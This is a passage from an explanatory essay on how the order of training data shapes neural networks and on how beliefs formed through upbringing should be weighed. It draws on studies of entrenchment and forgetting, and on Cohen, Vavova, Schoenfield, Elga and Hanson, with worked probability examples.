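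The definition of primacy sensitivity is meant to deal with this imbalance. If both models train on English until more of it no longer helps, it stops mattering that one saw more. Harwani and Zheng say that each half of training was largely long enough for that. It's hard to be sure, since the largest model processed only about 1.4 billion characters, little more than one for each of its weights. The picture experiments are more convincing. They had a similar imbalance, with 120,000 correct-label updates against 90,000, yet the wide networks ended up performing almost equally well. Wide networks may need fewer updates, though.

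Harwani and Zheng also ran an experiment in the reverse order, which gives some idea of how much the amount of material matters. Models with 100 million weights read English first and then only code, mathematics, German or Finnish. Mixing some of the later material into the English phase raised its share of the training text from 50% to 65%. The models improved at German and Finnish but hardly at all at code and mathematics, so neither seeing more of the material nor seeing it earlier always helps.

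A fairer test, which would be easy to run, would compare two models that each get exactly half their updates from English. One would train on no English in the first half and only English in the second. The other would follow the original schedule with a mixing rate of 20%, making the first half 20% English and the second half 80%. If the second model still predicted English better, the amount of English could not explain its advantage. Until someone tries this, the study is good evidence that early mixing is useful and weaker evidence that it works by protecting plasticity.

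### When later lessons erase earlier ones

Later training can also erase what a network learned earlier. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, and separately Roger Ratcliff, found this around 1990. In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, French (1999) describes how the finding raised doubts about the whole neural network approach just as researchers were solving its earlier problems.

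A network with only three weights shows how later training can undo part of what earlier training achieved. Its answer to question A is the first weight plus the second, and its answer to question B is the second plus the third. The right answers are 1 and −1, and all the weights start at 0. Training on A alone sets the first two weights to 0.5. Training on B alone then lowers the second and third weights by 0.75 each, to −0.25 and −0.75. B is now right, but the answer to A has fallen from 1 to 0.25 because both answers depend on the second weight.

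Yet one set of weights gives the correct answers to both questions, and the network converges on it if training alternates between A and B. Each further round of training on A and then B cuts the error on A to a quarter of its previous value, from 0.75 to 0.19 to 0.05.

Some researchers had argued that networks could never show an advantage for early words because they would forget them. Anderson and Cottrell (2001), in *Age of Acquisition in Connectionist Networks*, reply that such forgetting happens only when training on the early material stops. *Age of Acquisition Effect* similarly reports that early words keep their advantage for a long time if training continues to include them alongside the new ones. In a single run, Zevin and Seidenberg saw a network begin to shift from retaining early words to forgetting them. It slowly started to lose the words as they became rare, and a few more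 exposures were enough to stop the loss.

Early material tends to dominate when the network keeps training on it, and later material tends to dominate when it replaces the early material completely. Early experiences have an especially strong influence on agents that train on a stored record, because those experiences stay in the record and the agents train on them more often than on recent ones. Larger networks forget less because what they store overlaps less, and Mermillod and colleagues found that networks whose early lessons had become entrenched also forgot much less.

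A network can show both entrenchment and forgetting. By the end of training, Harwani and Zheng's narrow networks had largely lost the random labels they started with, but were still worse at the target for having learned them, so forgetting earlier training doesn't necessarily restore the capacity it used. Mermillod and colleagues therefore can't be quite right to describe entrenchment and forgetting as two ends of one scale, with too little plasticity at one end and too much at the other.

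### The same examples in another order

LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, avoided the problem of unequal amounts by giving every network the same examples equally often. The task was addition on a clock. On an ordinary 12-hour clock 9 + 5 makes 2, and LeDoux's clock had 9,973 hours. The networks trained on 300,000 sums, about 0.3% of all the possible ones, and then had to answer new ones:

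| Order of the sums within each epoch | Correct on new sums | Epochs of training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, in regular strides of 99 | 99.5% | 487 |
| Fixed, but arbitrary | 99.5% | 659 |
| Reshuffled every epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Fixed, sorted by answer | 0.01% (chance) | 5,000 |

Successful networks solve such sums by representing the numbers as combinations of waves. In the first network, the strongest wave had a frequency of 101 by the third epoch, and the other important waves were mostly built on it. That frequency comes from the order of the examples, since 9,973 divided by 99 is about 101. In the second network, a different frequency was strongest by the seventh epoch. In both networks, a strongest frequency had therefore emerged in roughly the first 1% of training, long before they could solve many new sums. In the second network, however, another frequency had overtaken it by the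 end of training.

LeDoux expects each feature a network learns to have its own critical period, which might come late in training if the network learns the feature late. This experiment couldn't test that, because the networks had only one thing to learn. Unlike in the other experiments, each fixed order repeated every epoch, so its effect came from which examples always followed which, not from which came first overall. The effect was much smaller when data was plentiful. On a clock of 97 hours, with over a quarter of the sums to learn from, networks also learned when the examples were reshuffled, and the fixed orders were only about 20% faster in a single run.

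Order seems to affect training stability less in larger language models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three orders based on the difficulty of the language, using the public Pythia models. All the models went through the same sequence of phases. Small ones trained less stably in random order, but the differences narrowed as the models got bigger. Sorting by difficulty also changed when the models saw each kind of source, so the study can't isolate the effect of difficulty.

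### Networks and children

The closest match with biology is in vision. Kittens with one eye covered from birth see worse the longer the cover stays on, and a short covering does most harm at a particular early age. The curves resemble those for a network trained on blurred pictures, but Achille and colleagues rescaled the graphs to compare their shapes, and an epoch doesn't correspond to any number of days. The kittens also had a second eye that worked normally, while the network had only blurred pictures. The experiment shows that learning alone can produce a critical period, but not that it does so in kittens, whose brains also have chemical controls on plasticity.

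Overlap between earlier and later learning has a more similar effect in people and networks. Starting Dutch late was less of a disadvantage for immigrants whose first language resembled it, much as Zevin and Seidenberg's network learned late words quickly when they shared letters and sounds with the early ones.

These networks have no equivalent of growing up. Only training changes a network's weights, so an untrained network stored for ten years is as plastic as it was on the first day. Age may matter more in children, since deaf children who encounter no language until late in childhood learn their first one less well than those who encounter one earlier. This doesn't prove that brains lose plasticity with time alone, because the children have learned plenty of other things by then.

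People also forget much less abruptly than standard neural networks do. They can usually learn one thing after another without losing the first, whereas a standard network needs the old material mixed in with the new. Mermillod and colleagues describe a possible explanation, in which a short-term memory gradually passes new information to a long-term one. Researchers have built networks with two memories to imitate this process.

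Early mixing is the remedy teachers could most easily copy, since nobody can reset part of a person's brain and keep the memories. The results with people are less encouraging so far. For the beekeepers, meeting every kind of safe bee early worked no better than meeting them in a random order. But a random order is already well mixed, so this result is little evidence about whether early mixing would help when lessons are normally taught in separate blocks.

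## Whether beliefs owed to upbringing can be trusted

People can often guess what they would have believed if they had been raised differently, though they can't rerun their lives to check, as researchers can rerun a network's training. Philosophers disagree about how much such a guess should reduce people's confidence in their current beliefs.

### Oxford or Harvard

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study because leaving Montreal for Europe sounded more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts, as he recalls in *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000). At Oxford he learned to ask whether a claim was analytic or synthetic. An analytic truth is true purely because of what its words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives the example "Pediatricians are doctors". "Pediatricians are rich" is synthetic,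 because its truth also depends on how much pediatricians earn.

The Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine argued that there are no analytic truths. Cohen hoped Quine was wrong, and after working hard on Quine's arguments he decided they were weak. But most people of Cohen's generation who had studied at Harvard agreed with Quine, and Cohen could not believe this was a coincidence. If he had gone to Harvard, he would probably have rejected analytic truths too. This disturbed him, because where someone studied is no evidence about whether analytic truths exist.

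Cohen had the same worry about politics and religion. He grew up in a communist family in a working-class part of Montreal and remained a firm egalitarian, but he suspected that a middle-class home would have given him milder views. He also imagined identical twins who grow up apart, one as a Presbyterian and the other as a Catholic. When they meet at 20, each already knows the other's arguments, and each realizes that she would probably have her sister's faith if they had swapped homes.

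His argument has three premises and a conclusion. "Grounds" here means whatever supports a belief, including arguments, evidence and religious experiences.

1. It is irrational to prefer one belief to a rival if you know that you have no good reason to prefer it.
2. You have no good reason to prefer it if you can't justifiably think that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival.
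3. Many people can see that they hold their belief instead of the rival because of their upbringing, and not because they have better grounds.
4. Those people's beliefs are therefore irrational.

Cohen was not sure that the argument was sound, but he found it hard to fault. The argument doesn't undermine the belief that the Earth is round, because people who believe this can point to overwhelming evidence, whatever their parents taught them. A Catholic might answer that she knows the case for Catholicism in more depth than any outsider, but her sister knows the Presbyterian case equally well. Saying that religion and politics are suspect anyway doesn't help either, since the Oxford example concerns a dry technical question.

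### Ordinary evidence of error

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that a belief's origins matter only when they give some ordinary reason to doubt it, chiefly that other capable people disagree. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) describes how White tested this on a version of Cohen's story in which Harvard has no graduate students, so nobody disagrees. Cohen should still worry if he knows that any students there would come to agree with Quine. White accepts this but explains it by familiar facts, such as students' tendency to follow their professors, and concludes that the worry is still about disagreement.

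Vavova replies that disagreement is only one sign of error. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but anyone who learned of the brainwashing would have good reason to doubt their beliefs.

Invented numbers help to separate the two. Suppose Cohen starts at even odds and thinks he judges such questions correctly nine times in ten. He accepts the distinction, so he is 90% sure of it. He then learns that Oxford graduates accept it 90% of the time if it is sound and 70% of the time if it isn't. His own acceptance now favours the distinction only 9 to 7, so he should be 56% sure. Finally he hears from a Harvard graduate who rejects it, and Harvard graduates reject it 70% of the time if it is sound and 90% if it isn't. This cancels the evidence of his own acceptance and leaves him at 50%. Most of the fall comes from learning how little an Oxford graduate's opinion depends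 on whether the distinction is sound, and only a little comes from the disagreement.

White could still count Oxford's influence on its students as ordinary evidence of error. The dispute is then mostly about whether to call that evidence "disagreement", since both philosophers think a belief's origins matter when they show that the believer may be unreliable.

### An independent reason to expect a mistake

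Vavova proposes that people should lower their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it.

In her main example, volunteers watch a short video, read some data and become convinced that pet therapy helps chronically ill patients. They then learn that hidden images in the video had primed half of them to find the data convincing. A volunteer can't answer, "The therapy works, so I must have been in the unprimed half", because that relies on the judgment in question. Suppose the therapy has a 50% chance of working, unprimed volunteers judge correctly nine times in ten, and primed ones always become convinced. Then 95% of volunteers will be convinced if the therapy works and 55% if it doesn't. A convinced volunteer should therefore be about 63% sure.

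Cohen seems to be in a similar position. He thought that Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers, yet they led their students to opposite views, so one of the schools had to be leading its students to a false view. If he had known that Quine was charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer was boring, he could reasonably have suspected that Harvard's students were easier to sway, and kept his belief.

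Vavova's principle doesn't require people to prove that they are reliable before they trust themselves. White had warned that requiring such proof would undermine nearly every belief, since nobody can check all their beliefs without relying on some of them. But if everything someone believes rests on the disputed belief, they have nothing independent to judge it by, and Vavova's principle does not require them to revise it. The principle is therefore less able to correct people whose upbringing shaped more of their outlook.

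### Several reasonable answers

Paleontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it would be odd to call either side irrational. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues from such cases that people can sometimes rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they have different standards for weighing it. For example, one person may care more about how simple a theory is, and another about how much it explains.

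If religion is a question with more than one rational answer, a religious home may give a child reasonable standards that support belief in God, while a secular home gives another child reasonable standards that support atheism. Learning that their homes influenced them would not show that either had reasoned badly. They could still be wrong, but Schoenfield points out that the same is true of someone who sits alone in a cave and weighs the arguments perfectly. If that person sets their own reasoning aside, they too have no reason to expect that they picked the right one of two rational answers. Demanding such a reason would require everyone to give up their opinions on these questions, including people whose upbringing did not influence them.

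Schoenfield thinks that Cohen has more reason to worry about his belief than a lifelong believer does. Childhood beliefs help form the rest of a person's outlook, so they probably fit it. Cohen already had standards when he arrived at Oxford, and his teachers may have led him to a belief that conflicts with those standards.

This defence depends on religious questions having more than one rational answer, which Schoenfield assumes without argument. It also does more to show that early beliefs are rational than that they are true. The children who thought people lived inside a hollow Earth had also made their beliefs fit together, but those beliefs were false.

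### Getting lucky

In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) also thinks that standards make the difference. Suppose that Oxford and Harvard teach the same standards, but students at both accept the local experts' arguments too easily. An Oxford graduate who learns this should lose confidence. Elga compares the graduate to a pilot who has calculated that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can impair judgment without warning. She should doubt her calculation even if it is perfect.

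Suppose instead that the schools teach different standards and that students apply them correctly. Elga thinks the Oxford graduate may then keep the belief and say, in effect, "I was lucky to go to the right school."

Elga defends this with a story about twins, Jill and Jack. Their parents tossed a coin to decide which baby would get a treatment that makes arguments for God more persuasive and which would get one with the opposite effect. If Jill sees a video of the toss, she should believe that it happened. She will still have some overall view about God, and she should accept that the toss helped to produce it. If it were never reasonable to hold a view that you knew came from chance, no reasonable person could discover that one of their views came from chance, which Elga considers absurd. Jill could try to become undecided, but in the story the treatment also affects how she responds to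 learning about it.

Schechter objects in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation* that being right by luck leaves something unexplained. If there are eight consistent sets of standards and only one is correct, someone who thinks God deliberately gave them the correct set can explain why their judgments are reliable. Someone who thinks God chose their set by tossing a coin three times can't, and their chance of getting the correct one was only one in eight. Neither person can independently prove that their judgments are reliable, but the second has more reason to worry.

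This is a good objection because most people already accept that a theory is worse if it treats something striking as an accident. The Oxford graduate may therefore have to lower their confidence to follow their own standards, though Schechter doesn't say by how much.

### Correcting for what came first

In the Overcoming Bias blog post *Evidence Order Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson treats the whole problem as an order effect. Schools teach children that their country is unusually justified in its wars, and the children later find out that foreign schools teach the same about theirs. Most people expect that they would still mostly favour their own country after sitting through the foreign lessons, and Hanson thinks they are right. Their opinion therefore depends on which lessons came first. An ideal learner's belief depends on the total evidence, not its order, so Hanson concludes that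 adults should correct for what they learned first. He thinks a summary of what others learned is usually enough to do this.

A reader's comment below the post accepts the principle but denies that it requires anyone to move towards the views of people who saw different evidence. The reader argues that you can check whether your own reasoning holds up, but the others may only be repeating what their group approves of. The reader makes an exception for people you have strong reason to think are at least as rational as you.

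How far to move depends on how much you trust the other person. Suppose that your evidence favours a claim 4 to 1, so you are 80% sure of it. Someone else started at even odds, saw different evidence and is now 75% sure that the claim is false:

| Chance that they would have said this whatever they saw | Strength of their opinion against the claim | Your new confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 to 1 | 57% |
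| 50% | 1.4 to 1 | 74% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 80% |

Order-independence alone doesn't require you to move from 80%. But staying there makes sense only if the other person's opinion carries no information, and Cohen's twins have no reason to think that about each other's opinions.

### Harder scrutiny for unwelcome evidence

The order in which people encounter evidence can affect what they believe, even when each step in their reasoning is reasonable. Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* revisits the capital punishment experiment in which the two sides ended further apart. Participants looked more closely at the studies they disliked, rather than ignoring them, and often found real faults.

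Kelly illustrates the difference with Cebes, who doubts that people have immortal souls and hears Socrates argue that they do. If Cebes rejects the argument simply because he thinks its conclusion is false, he is usually reasoning badly, because the new argument may mean that he is no longer justified in his old belief. But if his doubt makes him look harder and he finds a real flaw, he is right to reject the argument, even if he would have missed the flaw without that doubt.

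The same thing happens with rival explanations. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, a supporter may simply credit the penalty. An opponent is more likely to look for another explanation. An opponent who finds a plausible one should treat the figures as weaker evidence for deterrence than someone who hasn't thought of it should.

Suppose one study suggests that a penalty deters crime and another suggests that it doesn't. Each seems to favour its conclusion 3 to 1, but each has a hidden fault that makes it worthless. Someone who starts at 50% and reads the study supporting deterrence first becomes 75% sure that the penalty deters. They then examine the other study closely, find its fault and stay at 75%. Someone who reads the studies in the opposite order ends up at 25%. Anyone who examined both closely would stay at 50%.

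The two readers have not strictly broken Hanson's rule, because each knows of a fault that the other has missed, so they no longer have the same evidence. Kelly also treats how long to spend checking as a practical question, which might depend on whether you have a flight to catch. But readers who know they check unwelcome studies harder should expect to have missed some faults in the welcome ones. That is an independent reason of the kind Vavova describes, so they should be less than 75% sure even before rereading anything.

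### When the evidence itself is uncertain

The simplest form of Bayes' rule assumes that learners become certain of their evidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for when they don't. Suppose you see a jacket in poor light and start with even odds on whether it is green or blue. A green one is Anna's nine times in ten, and a blue one is hers one time in ten. By Jeffrey's rule,

chance that it is Anna's = 0.9 × chance that it is green + 0.1 × chance that it is blue.

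One glance leaves you 80% sure that the jacket is green, and a second leaves you 60% sure. Your confidence that it is Anna's goes to 74% and then to 58%. If the 60% glance comes first, you finish at 74%. Your final confidence seems to depend only on the last glance, and several philosophers have rejected the updating rule because of this.

According to Kelly, Marc Lange agrees that order should not matter but denies that Jeffrey's rule makes it matter. Lange's paper is about when two sensory experiences count as the same, which is important here because two glances can end at the same probability without being the same experience. A glance that moves you from 80% to 60% cuts the odds on green from 4 to 1.5, so it is evidence against green. A glance that moves you from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, so it is evidence for green. If the original two glances really swap places, the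 glance that now comes first cuts the odds from 1 to 0.375 and the other multiplies them by 4, so you finish at 1.5, or 60%, as before.

How far someone's belief has moved is a better guide to how they weighed the evidence than how sure they still are. People who compare their reactions to a book can overlook this. A believer who goes from 90% to 80% confidence after reading a sceptical book still sounds convinced, but the odds have fallen from 9:1 to 4:1. Equally strong evidence would take an undecided reader from 50% to 31%.

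### What to do with such a belief

People who doubt a belief can first try to recover it without relying on anything else they doubt. In *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily*, Schoenfield (2023) gives the example of worrying that you left the stove on. You remember cleaning it and would have noticed if it were on, so you can stop worrying. Sometimes holding a belief is itself evidence for it. If you think your grandmother grew up in Massachusetts, a relative probably told you so. Neither method restores a belief about reincarnation if you also doubt everything else your upbringing taught you on the subject.

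What to do next depends on whether the doubt leaves you exactly 50% sure or with no definite opinion. A tiny piece of evidence would sway someone who was at exactly 50%, but not someone with no definite opinion. If you are at 50%, keeping the belief makes you less accurate on average. On one common measure of accuracy, the penalty is the square of the distance between your confidence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the belief is true and 0 if it is false. The penalty for staying at 50% is always 0.25. The penalty for being 80% sure of something that is as likely to be false as true is either 0.04 or 0.64, an average of 0.34.

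Someone with no definite opinion has no probabilities from which to calculate that average. Schoenfield finds no other convincing reason, based on accuracy alone, for such a person to prefer having no opinion. Keeping the belief may therefore be acceptable, but this reasoning doesn't support the belief itself, and it would equally permit the Presbyterian twin to adopt her sister's faith.

For the Presbyterian twin, the main positions recommend different things:

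| Position | When she should lower her confidence |
|---|---|
| Cohen's argument | If she can't justifiably think that her grounds are better than her sister's, she should give up the belief |
| White | If the disagreement, or another ordinary sign of error, gives her reason to |
| Vavova | If she has a reason to expect a mistake that doesn't rely on her religion |
| Schoenfield | If her upbringing probably made her belief irrational, and not merely different |
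| Elga | If her upbringing probably made her break her own standards |
| Schechter | If she can't explain why her upbringing would have led her to the truth |
| Hanson | If she would believe something else after learning the same things in another order |

The twins could start by exchanging the faults they have found in each other's arguments. In the example of the two studies, this would bring both readers to 50%. If the twins still disagreed, they could ask whether they weigh the same evidence differently or whether one is still protecting what she learned first.
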